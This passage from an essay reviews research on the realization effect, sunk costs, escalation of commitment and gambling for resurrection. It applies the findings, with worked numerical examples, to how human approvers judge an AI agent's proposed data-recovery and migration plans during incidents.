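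Forced sales of investments avoid some of these problems, because the investor does not choose when to settle. Meyer and Pagel (2022), in *Fully Closed*, studied people whose mutual funds shut down, which turned their gains or losses into cash. Investors reinvested 83% of the cash after a gain but only 40% after a loss. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, investors with settled losses were also less willing to reinvest than those whose losses were still on paper. The evidence for caution after a settled loss extends beyond small laboratory stakes. However, these investors were deciding about their own savings, whereas an approver usually decides about someone else's data.

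### When the odds favor success

Imas's lottery usually loses and occasionally pays a lot, so it is positively skewed. Merkle and colleagues ran the same experiment on 304 new participants with two other lotteries that had about the same average return. One was an even bet, and the other usually won a little and occasionally lost the whole stake. The table shows how much participants who were behind after three rounds changed their stakes before the last round.

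| Lottery | Chance of winning | Payout if won | Change, open loss | Change, settled loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive skew | 1 in 6 | 7 × stake | +4 cents | −12 cents | 16 cents |
| Even bet | 1 in 2 | 2.33 × stake | 0 | −8 cents | 8 cents |
| Negative skew | 5 in 6 | 1.4 × stake | −4 cents | −9 cents | 5 cents |

None of the three differences is statistically significant. Merkle and colleagues conclude that the realization effect requires positive skew because the effect is strongly significant for the positively skewed lottery when they combine participants who had won with those who had lost. The other two lotteries showed no significant effect after gains either.

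The model can explain this, because an open loss should encourage gambling less when the gamble cannot cancel it. With the negatively skewed lottery, the most anyone could win in the last round was 80 cents, so a participant who had lost €2 could not get back to zero. The even bet, which could win at most €2.66, allows a small test of this idea. Among the 22 people with open losses, those who were too far down to break even cut their stakes by 38 cents on average, while those who could still break even raised theirs by 11 cents. The difference is in the predicted direction but not significant.

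There are two reasons not to read too much into the missing effect. Only 37 people were behind in the even-bet experiment, too few to detect a modest difference. In the negatively skewed lottery, participants with open losses had already staked €1.67 of a possible €2.00 in the third round, which left them little room to increase.

Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, found a similar result with a different task, in which participants chose their own lotteries and tended to pick negatively skewed ones. They took less risk after a loss, even one that was still open, and more after a gain. Whether the result had been settled made little difference. This makes it less likely that the high stakes alone hid an effect in Merkle and colleagues' experiment.

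### Fixes that usually work

An incident in progress resembles an open loss, so if Imas is right, an approver should be most tempted to take risks while it lasts. But many proposed fixes, such as a restart or a rollback, differ from Imas's lottery because they usually work and rarely make things much worse.

Suppose the agent in the worked case proposes plan C, a repair on the live system. It has a 95% chance of restoring 60 of the 100 missing units and a 5% chance of restoring none and destroying another 100 that customers are still using. Its expected recovery is 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 100 = 52 units, 3 fewer than the certain 55 from plan A. Plan C's skewness is about −4.1, far more negative than that of Merkle and colleagues' negatively skewed lottery, which is about −1.8.

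Plan C offers little to someone who wants to break even, because even its good outcome leaves 40 units missing. The laboratory results therefore give no reason to expect an open loss to make an approver accept the plan. Prospect theory implies that the approver would firmly reject it. The table applies the value and weighting functions from the 1992 paper to plan C and to a long shot, with a safe alternative for each.

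| Option | Counted from before the incident | Counted from the damaged state |
|---|---|---|
| Plan C | −77.9 | 14.7 |
| Plan A, a certain 55 units | −64.1 | 34.0 |
| Long shot, a 10% chance of all 100 units | −100.3 | 10.7 |
| Copying out a certain 20 units | −106.4 | 14.0 |

Plan C does worse than plan A from either reference point, largely because the approver weights a 5% chance of disaster as if it were about 11%. This assumes that the approver reads the 5% and takes it seriously. People tend to give rare events less weight when they learn the odds from experience than when someone states them, a finding from earlier research that Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023) mention in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*. A plan like C has about a 36% chance of working 20 times in a row. An approver who has seen such a run may treat the repair as a sure 60 units and approve it over plan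 A, a serious mistake that the loss would not have caused.

Wariness left over from an earlier incident would help here, because it would make the approver more likely to reject plan C. If the chance of disaster were only 1%, the same wariness would do harm, because plan C would then be worth 58.4 units on average, 3.4 more than plan A.

The long shot is much closer to Imas's lottery. Suppose several ordinary fixes have failed and the surviving copy is so damaged that the team can read only 20 of the original 100 units from it. The agent proposes an experimental repair that uses up the copy, with a 10% chance of restoring all 100 units and a 90% chance of restoring none. Its expected recovery is 10 units, half of what the team could get by saving the readable units. An approver who measures losses from before the incident prefers the repair, because a 90% chance of losing all 100 units feels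 slightly better than a certain loss of 80. An approver who has accepted the loss and measures from the damaged state prefers to save the 20 units.

The difference between an open and a settled loss should matter most in this case, which probably arises late in an incident, after the routine fixes have failed. If copying could save nothing, the long shot would be the right choice, provided that trying it used few resources and put nothing else at risk. The approver would then be wrong to pass up the 20 units.

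Plan B, an even bet, falls between these cases. Merkle and colleagues' even-bet experiment suggests that an open loss has little effect on a single choice of this kind, and their model is consistent with this. If losses count double and 100 units are still missing, plan A is worth 2 × 55 = 110 and plan B is worth 0.5 × 2 × 100 = 100, so the approver chooses plan A. The earlier prospect theory calculation narrowly favored plan B. However, plan B could cancel the whole loss, and the 22 participants with open losses seemed to care about that. They were also choosing how much to stake, not whether to give up a certain 55 units. The result makes it less likely that approvers will systematically prefer plan B, but does not rule it out.

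The forecast changes when people face a series of even bets. Heimer and colleagues offered people a series of fair bets, each with an even chance of doubling or losing 50 cents, and let them stop at any point. More than 80% of the plans participants made beforehand involved stopping sooner after losses than after gains. Such a plan gives the whole series a positive skew, even though each bet has none, which may be why people start. In practice, participants abandoned their plans once they were losing, and they were more likely to stop after winning.

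The same thing happened among 187,521 customers of an online brokerage, which required them to set limits on gains and losses whenever they opened a position. The most common response to a growing loss was to move the loss limit further away. These traders had real money at stake, and most had set their loss limit only hours earlier. They could hope that the price would recover, as an approver may hope that the next repair will work.

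An agent that proposes one repair after another could put an approver in a similar position, especially if the team had agreed to stop after a certain number of failures. Each proposal might be an even bet that the approver would judge sensibly if it were the only one. But according to Zhang and colleagues, Heimer's research implies that loss chasing emerges only after at least 27 rounds of fair bets, and few incidents are likely to involve that many repairs.

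## The view that people persist because the plan is theirs

Chasing a loss requires a gamble that could win it back, but people also continue failing plans when no such gamble is available. In 1981, when the US Congress was deciding whether to keep funding the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, Senator Denton said that ending a project that had already cost $1.1 billion would mishandle taxpayers' money. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, quote him as an example of past spending determining future spending, though they acknowledge that he may have had other motives.

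People might persist with a plan to justify having chosen it, to avoid waste or to protect a reputation. These motives come from a person's history with the plan and don't depend on their taste for risk. An approver with these motives might allow the next stage of a repair because they approved the last one, even if the repair could never recover everything.

### Staw's two divisions

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw tested whether the wish to justify a choice makes people persist with it. About 240 business students each played an executive at a company with falling earnings and two divisions, consumer products and industrial products. Half of the students chose which division would get $10 million for research and development, and the other half read that someone else had already chosen. Everyone then saw results for the next five years. Half of each group saw that the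 funded division had recovered while the other had declined further, and the rest saw the reverse. The students then divided another $20 million between the divisions.

| Average given to the division funded earlier | It had done badly | It had done well |
|---|---|---|
| The student had chosen it | $13.0 million | $9.2 million |
| Someone else had chosen it | $9.4 million | $8.4 million |

Bad news raised the allocation by nearly $4 million among students who had made the first choice, but by only about $1 million among those who had inherited it. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, in which people whose choice turned out badly put in more money so that it may still succeed and they will not have to admit a mistake.

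The difference between the rows could also reflect students' preferences. Those who picked a division presumably thought it the better one, whereas some of those who inherited a choice would have picked the other. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind in 2009. It easily explains why people who chose allocated more, but less easily why bad news raised their allocations so much more than good news did.

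The students also had no way to work out the right answer. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) point out in *Escalation Bias* that the case gave no expected returns on the new money, so a sensible person could have favored either division. Staw found that responsibility changed what people did, but his result doesn't show whether the change was for the worse.

### Money already spent

Arkes and Blumer varied the money already spent and mostly did not vary responsibility. In their best-known questionnaire, students imagined running an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a competitor began selling a faster and much cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the research funds to finish the plane. In another group, only 10 of 60 said they would spend a last $1 million to start the same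 inferior plane from nothing. The researchers suspected that a $1 million plane might sound shoddy, so they changed the figure to $10 million for 60 more students, and again 10 said yes.

Spending also changed people's estimates of success. Students who read that the project was nearly finished put its chance of financial success at 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 34 for those who read that it had not begun. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism led people to continue or came from having decided to. In the worked case, plan B needs a 0.55 chance of working to match plan A. An approver who added the same seven points to the agent's estimate of 0.50 would put it at 0.57 and approve plan B, and the decision would appear to rest on the odds alone.

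Their field experiment is often cited as the demonstration with real money. The researchers randomly charged the first 60 people to buy season tickets at a university theater $15 (full price), $13 or $8, and dropped six who were buying as couples. Over the first five plays, people who paid $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those who paid $13 and 3.29 for those who paid $8. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

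This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The differences in the first half were significant only on one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Over the whole season, the price paid had no significant effect. A $7 discount also had no more effect than a $2 one, although it left a much smaller sunk cost.

Arkes and Blumer thought people persist because they don't want to appear wasteful, even to themselves. They asked 89 people to imagine cooking two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $3 and one for $5, and having to throw one away. Most had no preference, but 21 would eat the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 one. In another questionnaire, people considered buying a bankrupt competitor's printing press for $10,000. The press was the same improvement over their current one in both versions of the story, but 49 of 64 would buy it if they had just spent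 $200,000 on trucks, and only 43 of 81 if they had just spent it on a press. So a dislike of waste can also make people turn down a good new option, if taking it would make a recent purchase look pointless. An engineer who has just spent the night building a replacement server might reject a quicker fix for the same reason.

*Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a registered replication of later work by Arkes, reproduced two of three studies. In one of them, participants rated minimizing waste as their most important reason.

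One of Arkes and Blumer's own checks does not fit well with their account. In a questionnaire about two ski trips booked for the same weekend, 33 of 61 students chose a $100 trip over a $50 one that they expected to enjoy more. The researchers interpreted this as a sunk cost effect. When they changed the story so that both trips were free prizes, 44 of 86 students chose the trip worth $100, although they had spent nothing. These students may have disliked forgoing something worth $100, which is a kind of waste aversion, or they may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip despite what the story told them.

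Economics lessons made no difference. Of 61 economics students who had studied sunk cost in lectures and in their textbook that term, 20 chose the more expensive trip, about the same share as among psychology students who had never taken an economics course.

### Whether the value curve already explains it

Arkes and Blumer thought that prospect theory described the behavior well and that the dislike of waste was the psychology behind it. Their argument begins with an example from Thaler. Two friends have tickets to a football game, one won in a contest and one bought for $12, and a blizzard begins. Suppose that sitting through the storm is exactly as bad as the game is good. The friend with the free ticket is then indifferent, but the friend who paid will want to go. Prospect theory's value curve flattens as losses grow, so the storm hurts less on top of a $12 loss than it does alone.

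We can quantify this with the 1992 value function. If the storm is as bad as losing $20, its value is −31.4, and the value of the game must be +31.4 to offset it. If the friend who paid stays home, the $12 loss is worth −20.0. Going combines the $12 and the storm into a $32 loss, worth −47.5, and adds the game, for a total of −16.1, which is less bad than staying home. Arkes and Blumer add that stopping a project makes its loss certain, and people find certain losses especially hard to accept.

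This calculation does not depend on who made the original choice. The paying friend would want to go even if somebody else had picked the game, as long as they counted the $12 as their own loss. Prospect theory therefore does not easily explain Staw's lower row, where students saw the same company results as everyone else but gave the failing division much less. A defender could reply that people who inherit a failure start counting from the day they arrive, so they leave out the old loss. Responsibility would then matter because it sets the reference point, and explaining the result would not require a separate wish to be proved right.

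The two explanations predict different choices when the failing plan is the safe one. In one version of the worked case, plan A looks set to save only 30 units after six hours of work. Prospect theory favors plan B over the certain 30 units whether outcomes are counted from before the incident (−58.8 against −94.6) or from the damaged state (24.2 against 19.9). An approver who stuck with plan A would therefore need some other reason, and attachment to the six hours is an obvious candidate. Prospect theory could still accommodate the choice if the approver kept a separate account for plan A, with the hours as a loss that abandoning the plan would make final. That explanation would be hard to tell from self-justification.

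The way a choice is presented may determine whether people treat it as part of an earlier one. In *How Do Prior Outcomes Affect Risk Attitude?*, Weber and Zuchel (2005) compared escalation with the house money effect by presenting the same decision in different ways. Participants took more risk after losses than after gains when the decision was presented as managing a portfolio, but less when it was presented as a two-stage bet. Weber and Zuchel count the portfolio result as escalation, though it concerns how much risk people took and would also fit the break-even effect. An agent's request to continue to stage four of five resembles the portfolio, while a newly worded proposal for another repair is more like a new bet. The agent's wording could therefore affect whether people approve, although decisions about money in an experiment are very different from decisions about a database.

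### The same experiment with different results

Armstrong and colleagues expected to find escalation in marketing. They used Staw's own case materials, changed the subject from research to advertising or product design, and had every participant make the first choice, because Staw had found the strongest effect in that condition. Some participants saw five years of results and others five quarters, in case people persist only when it seems too early to judge. The seven comparisons included 365 participants, all business students. The table gives the share of the $20 million that participants gave to the division they had chosen, alongside Staw's figures.

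| Decision | Results shown | People | After bad news | After good news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research, Staw | Years | 119 | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Advertising, MBA students | Years | 79 | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising, undergraduates | Years | 26 | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising, undergraduates | Quarters | 28 | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising, New Zealand | Years | 56 | 49.8% | 50.4% |
| Advertising, New Zealand | Quarters | 49 | 58.1% | 54.2% |
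| Product design, New Zealand | Years | 59 | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Product design, New Zealand | Quarters | 68 | 47.5% | 56.3% |

Bad news increased the share of funds reinvested in only two of the seven comparisons, and neither increase was statistically significant. Averaged over all seven, people reinvested 54.1% after bad news and 55.2% after good news. Several comparisons are too small to be strong evidence alone, but together they are hard to reconcile with the 19-point gap Staw found. Most participants said they were spreading money across the company under uncertainty. Armstrong and colleagues also cite an earlier replication by Singer and Singer, in which 96 people who were responsible for the first choice and got bad news reinvested 46% of the funds.

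Everyone in the marketing experiments had made the first choice, so those experiments could not test whether responsibility matters. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran all four of Staw's conditions with Polish speakers. After they removed people who had answered implausibly fast or slowly, 365 remained. Participants gave somewhat more to divisions that had done well. Whether they had made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect (*p* = 0.83), and bad news did not particularly affect those who had (*p* = 0.70).

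Staw's students had to write a short justification of their first choice. Białek and colleagues left this step out because writing might also improve memory of the details. But if people escalate in order to justify themselves, writing down their reasons could be what commits them. The Polish result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that having made a choice is enough to cause escalation, and weaker evidence against the effect of Staw's full procedure. Approval software that asks for a written reason would be closer to Staw's procedure than software with only an Approve button.

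Other attempts have given mixed results. Białek and colleagues list one that found escalation in simulated management decisions, and another that found it among German but not Chinese participants. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) was preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their plan in advance, and reports partial support for Staw.

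Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, rebuilt Staw's experiment using the standard methods of experimental economics. They varied whether participants were responsible for the earlier investment, whether the news about it was good or bad, and whether the news came with a financial gain or loss. Both responsibility for the investment and a financial loss changed how people reacted to bad news, which gives some support to each explanation. The result also suggests why other studies failed to reproduce Staw's finding, since participants may not feel an invented division's poor earnings as a loss.

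### What the meta-analyses add

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) brought together more than 35 years of research on what causes escalation. According to *The psychology of project termination*, a paper for project managers, researchers had studied three of the causes in far more detail than the rest: sunk cost, self-justification and how close the project was to completion. The amount of research on a cause doesn't show how strong it is.

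The more useful figures on effect size come from research on sunk cost. Wang and Keil (2007), in *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, combined 20 experiments and found a large effect, stronger for information technology projects than for others. That difference may be relevant because approvers work on computer systems, but a software project that lasts months is not much like an incident that lasts hours. The result would also reflect any bias in which experiments were published.

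Nearness to completion is a particular problem for this literature because it usually rises with the money spent. In Arkes and Blumer's scenario, the airline had spent 90% of the budget and the project was 90% finished. Their comparison therefore can't separate the effect of having already spent $9 million or more from the effect of being nearly done. The same is true of a recovery plan at stage four of five.

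The method used to test for sunk cost may also influence the result. Białek and colleagues describe work by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), who gave the same participants both hypothetical scenarios and a task in which they had to act. Participants showed the usual sunk cost effect in the scenarios, but in the task they were less inclined to continue after spending more. Most of the experiments behind the view that people persist because the plan is theirs use hypothetical scenarios.

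### Effort instead of money

During an incident people mostly spend effort and time, but for some years there was only weak evidence that past effort affects decisions in the same way as money already spent. In *Throwing good effort after bad*, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) describe a 2009 study which found that people who had worked harder at choosing a product were more likely to keep it when a slightly better one appeared. They report that a series of direct replications in 2010 did not find this. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, did find something similar. Their participants worked at a task to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for a clearly better one, but 23% kept the ticket they had earned. People's general reluctance to give up things they own explained only about a third of this.

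Bogdanov and colleagues thought that earlier studies had tested the wrong kind of choice. People in those studies chose between two products, one of which took more effort, so they got a product either way. Someone who abandons an unfinished project gets nothing for their effort, and an approver deciding whether to continue a half-finished plan faces this kind of choice.

They tested it with 36 students in a laboratory and 89 people online. Participants saw a proposed project with a stated difficulty and a 40%, 50% or 60% chance of success, and decided whether to invest by solving an arithmetic problem. Some projects then ended. Others needed a second problem, with a new difficulty and new odds, and participants could continue or abandon the project. Success depended only on the stated odds, not on whether participants solved the problems correctly.

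People were much more willing to take on a problem when they had already solved one for the same project. In the fitted model, a typical laboratory participant facing a project with an even chance of success invested about 75% of the time when starting afresh and 93% when continuing. For the online group, the figures were about 62% and 93%.

Part of this gap may be sensible. Participants knew that a project might need a second problem, as two-thirds did. Accepting a new project could therefore mean solving two problems, while continuing an old one meant solving one more and finishing. Participants also faced the choice to continue only if they had accepted the project, so they may have already turned projects down when they were bored or tired. A fairer test compares projects that began with a hard problem to those that began with an easier one, because both had one problem left. A harder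 first problem made people more likely to continue only when the second was hard too, and the researchers acknowledge that someone who has just solved a hard problem may feel ready for another.

The participants put in all this effort themselves, but in an incident the agent may have done most of the work, so an approver may be less inclined to persist.

### Being seen to stop

Persisting can also be a way of looking reliable. Umphres (2020) ran four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults. Observers rated decision makers who put in more after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. When there had been no earlier investment, observers preferred people who did not put money in. Observers also rewarded persistence with real money, which suggests that their ratings were sincere.

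In those conditions, someone who expects to be judged by others has a good private reason to carry on, even if the organization loses by it. Armstrong and colleagues make the same point about managers who want to keep a bad mark off their record. Mattei (2026), in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, goes further, arguing that social pressure does more than faulty reasoning to make people honor sunk costs. In three preregistered studies, people persisted to protect their reputation and relationships, especially when others had also invested or when sticking with a plan signaled reliability. The tendency faded when there was no audience and no obligation. The studies were designed so that continuing did not simply serve to avoid waste. Another chapter reports that voters reward politicians who stay committed.

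This account could explain some of the null results, since anonymous participants splitting imaginary money have nobody to impress. It also makes an awkward prediction for incidents, which usually have an audience, as colleagues follow the approvals live and often review them afterwards. An approver who halts a restore at stage three has their name on a visible failure, whereas if they let it run and it fails, people may blame the plan. But the approver's colleagues are engineers, who may well think more of someone who stops a bad repair in time. Neither Umphres nor Mattei tested an audience like that.

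An experiment on what kind of accountability reduces escalation, by Simonson and Staw (1992), has also failed to replicate. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a failed two-study attempt by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021), who had strengthened the manipulation.

People can also carry a reputation or regret from one plan to the next. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester ran two experiments with innovation managers, comparing those who had earlier kept a failing project going with those who had dropped a promising one too soon. The two mistakes affected how far the managers later escalated in different ways. An approver's record in earlier incidents may therefore matter as well as the current loss.

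### Whether a fresh approver inherits the loss

Suppose a staged repair stalls at the third of five stages as the shift changes. The engineer who approved the first three stages goes home, and a colleague who has never seen the plan takes over. If people persist because they are responsible for the plan, the colleague should judge it with more detachment. If they persist because of the loss itself, the handover makes a difference only if the colleague does not adopt that loss as their own. A colleague who reads "100 units still missing" at the top of the handover note may measure losses from the level before the incident and be as inclined to continue as the engineer who left.

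The corporate evidence favors the view that people persist because the plan is theirs. In BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms' investment decisions*, Guenzel describes executives who put more money into their own past decisions but not into a predecessor's. Staw's findings on inherited choices also support this view.

Arkes and Blumer's questionnaires suggest that responsibility explains the smaller part of the effect of prior spending, at least in a story where participants have nothing at stake. They rewrote the airline story in the third person, so that participants judged, as outsiders, a decision for a company called Acme. When told that Acme had already spent the $10 million, 37 of 58 (64%) would finish the plane, significantly fewer than the 85% of those who imagined themselves as president. But outsiders were also less willing to start the plane from nothing, and only 2 of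 37 would do so. The gap between finishing and starting was therefore 58 percentage points for outsiders and 69 for imagined presidents.

People will even persist because of what someone else has invested. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Olivola (2018) in which people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake because someone else had put time, effort and money into baking it. They also cite a finding that doctors will continue an unsuccessful treatment that they would not start for another patient with identical symptoms. An approver who had approved none of a plan could likewise let it continue because the team had worked on it all night.

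A 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt is the most direct test of whether changing who is responsible reduces escalation. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists its outcome as mixed.

Approvers often fall between the two rows of Staw's table. The agent devised the plan, so it is not the approver's own choice as the division was the student's, but the approver accepted it and may have to explain why. Their responsibility also grows with each stage they approve. The evidence suggests that a colleague who takes over at stage three would find it somewhat easier to stop the repair than the engineer who approved it, but that the loss and other people's effort would still influence the colleague. If so, replacing the decision maker would help less than Staw's table implies.

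## The view that continuing a costly plan is often reasonable

A colleague who takes over a stalled repair and continues it may be right to do so. Sunk costs should not count in themselves, but the spending has usually changed something relevant to the decision. It may have reduced the remaining work or shown how hard the job is. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that people often have good reason to let past spending guide them, because it carries information, affects their reputation or leaves them short of money and time. Gwern Branwen's online review *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* goes further, suggesting that much of the apparent bias in individuals reflects learning or thoughtlessness, though sunk costs are probably a real problem in large organizations.

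### Less left to pay

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that the more parents have already invested in their young, the more committed they are to them. Dawkins and Carlisle replied in 1976 that a parent could ignore past investment and still favor an older offspring, because it needs less further care.

Branwen recounts a 1991 experiment on mice by Maestripieri and Alleva that separated the effect of past care from the effect of current litter size. Some mothers nursed eight pups for eight days, then lost four of them a few hours before the researchers introduced a male intruder. They defended the litter no harder than mothers that had only ever nursed four. Mothers that still had eight pups fought harder.

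Branwen also lists several experiments on people, the earliest by Conlon and Garland (1993), in which nearness to completion mattered more than the money spent. These results make persistence easier to defend, but being nearly finished is a good reason to continue only if the remaining work is cheap and safe.

### A half-executed migration

Suppose an agent's recovery plan is to move customer records from a failing storage system to a new one. Halfway through, an alarm stops the move and the agent asks whether to continue. The approver can let the agent continue, roll back the move, or freeze it for 12 hours until specialists arrive to finish it.

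The half-changed state is dangerous because some programs write to the old system and others to the new one, so the two sets of records increasingly disagree. Each hour in this state carries a 2% chance of an error that costs $500,000 to fix, which is an expected cost of $10,000 an hour. Staff cost $1,000 per hour of work, and a failed move or rollback costs $300,000 to clean up.

Continuing takes 5 hours and has a 5% chance of failing, which the specialists would cut to 1%. Rolling back has a 2% chance of failing and takes 8 hours, because engineers must also copy back the changes customers have made since. It also leaves the team with the old system, which will cost $40,000 to repair. The table gives average future costs in thousands of dollars.

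| Option | Staff | Time in the half-changed state | Risk of failure | Repairing the old system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go on | 5 | 50 | 15 | 0 | 70 |
| Roll back | 8 | 80 | 6 | 40 | 134 |
| Freeze, then finish | 5 | 170 | 3 | 0 | 178 |

Continuing the migration is right, and would be even if the old system needed no repair. Freezing it is the worst option, though it looks cautious, because it keeps the records in the dangerous state longest. A reviewer who saw only that the team had continued a troubled migration might call this escalation of commitment, even though the money already spent is not part of the calculation.

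Now suppose the move is 70% complete and software is keeping the two systems in sync. Staying in this state costs only $500 an hour, the price of running both systems, and rolling back takes 6 hours. The accounts still to be moved, the remaining 30%, are the largest and most complex. Moving them will take 20 hours, and continuing has a 25% chance of failing because the new system has mishandled similar accounts. The specialists would reduce that chance to 10%.

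| Option | Staff | Time in the half-changed state | Risk of failure | Repairing the old system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go on | 20 | 10 | 75 | 0 | 105 |
| Roll back | 6 | 3 | 6 | 40 | 55 |
| Freeze, then finish | 20 | 16 | 30 | 0 | 66 |

Continuing is now the worst choice. It would be worse than rolling back even if the last 30% took only 5 hours, because most of its expected loss comes from the risk of failure. Freezing is nearly as good as rolling back, and the table slightly undervalues it, because specialists could still roll back in the morning if they found the accounts hopeless.

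An approver could make a mistake here that looks like careful analysis. If the team has already spent $60,000 and the approver adds that "waste" to the cost of rolling back, the total rises to $115,000 and rolling back looks like the worst option. An approver who leaves out the $60,000 but badly wants to finish can still justify continuing by believing that the chance of failure is below about 8%. Arkes and Blumer's students made this kind of error when they rated a project's prospects higher when it was nearly complete.

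### What past spending reveals

Past spending can also be evidence of how much more a plan needs. McAfee and colleagues consider a project whose total cost nobody knows in advance. The decision to continue depends on the chance that the next installment will finish the project, given that the earlier ones did not. The amount already spent is irrelevant only if that chance stays constant, which they regard as a rather special case.

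Failed attempts can raise or lower the chance that the next one succeeds. If a clean copy of the data is certain to be in one of ten equally likely archives, the first archive has a 1 in 10 chance of holding it. After six empty archives, the next has a 1 in 4 chance, so someone who thought the search worth starting should be keener to continue. Now suppose a repair tool has an even chance of working on this kind of file and, if it does work, each attempt succeeds half the time. The chance of success is 1 in 4 on the first attempt, 1 in 6 after one failure and 1 in 10 after two, so each failure is a reason to be less keen to continue.

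McAfee and colleagues also point out that people with little time left have less chance to recoup the cost of starting something new. If customers need their records in three hours, a better plan that takes four won't help. Large losses can even be a reason to continue, because they suggest that results vary widely, and wide variation is valuable to someone who can keep the good results and walk away from the bad ones. This argument applies only when the organization can walk away, as it can from a staged repair on a spare copy but not from a repair on the only copy.

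People with limited memory have another reason to look at past spending. Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, describe an investor who remembers what a project cost to start but has forgotten how profitable it was expected to be. The investor can then treat a high starting cost as a sign that the original forecast was good.

Suppose a migration is equally likely to be worth $5,000 or $15,000, and the engineer who starts it knows which. Starting costs either $1,000 or $8,000, and everyone expects finishing to cost $2,000. The engineer will start a cheap migration whatever it is worth, but an expensive one only if it is worth $15,000. Then the cost of finishing jumps to $12,000, and a successor who knows the starting cost but not the migration's value has to decide whether to finish. The successor should finish the expensive migration, because it must be worth $15,000, and abandon the cheap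 one, which is worth only $10,000 on average.

Baliga and Ely tested the idea in a lab experiment. Participants learned what a project would pay and what it cost to start, and later what it would cost to finish. When they could still see all the figures, they were less likely to finish projects that had cost more to start, the reverse of the usual sunk cost effect. When they had to remember the payoff, they were roughly 20 to 30% more likely to finish a project with a high starting cost than one with a low one. An approver who inherits a plan without a record of why the team chose it is in a similar position, but one who can read the original reasons has much less justification for inferring them from the hours spent.

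The migration example also shows why field data can exaggerate the bias. People who pay a lot to start something tend to value it more, so they would finish it more often even if they ignored what they paid.

Branwen collects other findings that fit a learning explanation, such as experiments in which people took longer to give up when feedback about profits was noisy. Branwen also counts as support the finding that economics professors honor sunk costs despite their training, but a stubborn bias would produce the same result. Branwen's request for evidence that honoring sunk costs does harm is more convincing. In one study the review cites, people's answers to sunk cost questions had a correlation of only 0.13 with an index of bad outcomes such as bankruptcy and missed flights, after the researchers controlled for decision-making style.

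### A reputation for finishing

Observers reward people who persist, and they may have good reason to. *Staying the Course*, by Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, reports three preregistered experiments with 3,888 people. Observers entrusted 29% more money to decision makers who had escalated their commitment, and those decision makers returned 15% more than the ones who had cut back. Persistence was therefore an accurate sign of trustworthiness, though an organization gains from it only if the trust is worth more than the project loses.

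Consistency can have value even without an audience. IESE's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) summarizes an argument by Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie that people's preferences are often incomplete. Someone who cannot rank two options has to choose arbitrarily, and sticking with that choice avoids the losses that come from going back and forth. An approver who cannot say whether it's better to save the billing records or the customer messages first should probably not switch halfway. The argument does not support continuing a plan the approver can see is worse.

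### Gambling for resurrection

Continuing a plan can also be reasonable for the people who approve it, even when it is bad for everyone else. Branwen gives the example of Concorde, the supersonic airliner for which the sunk cost fallacy is also called the Concorde fallacy. The British government privately thought the project was a commercial disaster, but at each stage the politicians and officials involved found that continuing it was in their own interest.

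The conflict is sharpest when further losses would not make the decision maker any worse off. Suppose the manager in the worked case, with 100 units of data missing, will be dismissed unless the team restores at least 90. Dismissal is the worst that can happen to the manager, however much data the company loses. Plan A restores 55 units for certain, and plan B has an even chance of restoring all 100. The agent also offers plan D, which has a 10% chance of restoring everything and a 90% chance of destroying another 200 units.

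| Plan | Average result for the organization | Manager's chance of keeping the job |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | +55 units | 0 |
| Plan B | +50 units | 50% |
| Plan D | −170 units | 10% |

The manager prefers plan B to plan A. If plan B is not available, the manager prefers plan D, which on average leaves the organization 225 units worse off than plan A. Economists and political scientists call this *gambling for resurrection*. The owners of an insolvent firm have the same incentive. If the firm has $60 million and owes $100 million, the owners get nothing if they stop. A venture with a 20% chance of turning the $60 million into $150 million, and an 80% chance of leaving $10 million, lowers the firm's average value to $38 million but gives the owners an average of $10 million, at the lenders' expense.

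Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied the idea to war. In their model, a head of state knows more than the voters about how an intervention is likely to go, and the way voters deal with this disadvantage gives some leaders a reason to take risks. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, showed that the result doesn't need hidden information. Their leader cares only about staying in office, which is worth 1, while removal is worth 0. The outcome of the war, *x*, runs from 0 to 1, and a better outcome makes each of *n* supporters more likely to back the leader. The leader's chance of surviving is approximately

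Φ(√*n* × (*x* − ½)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

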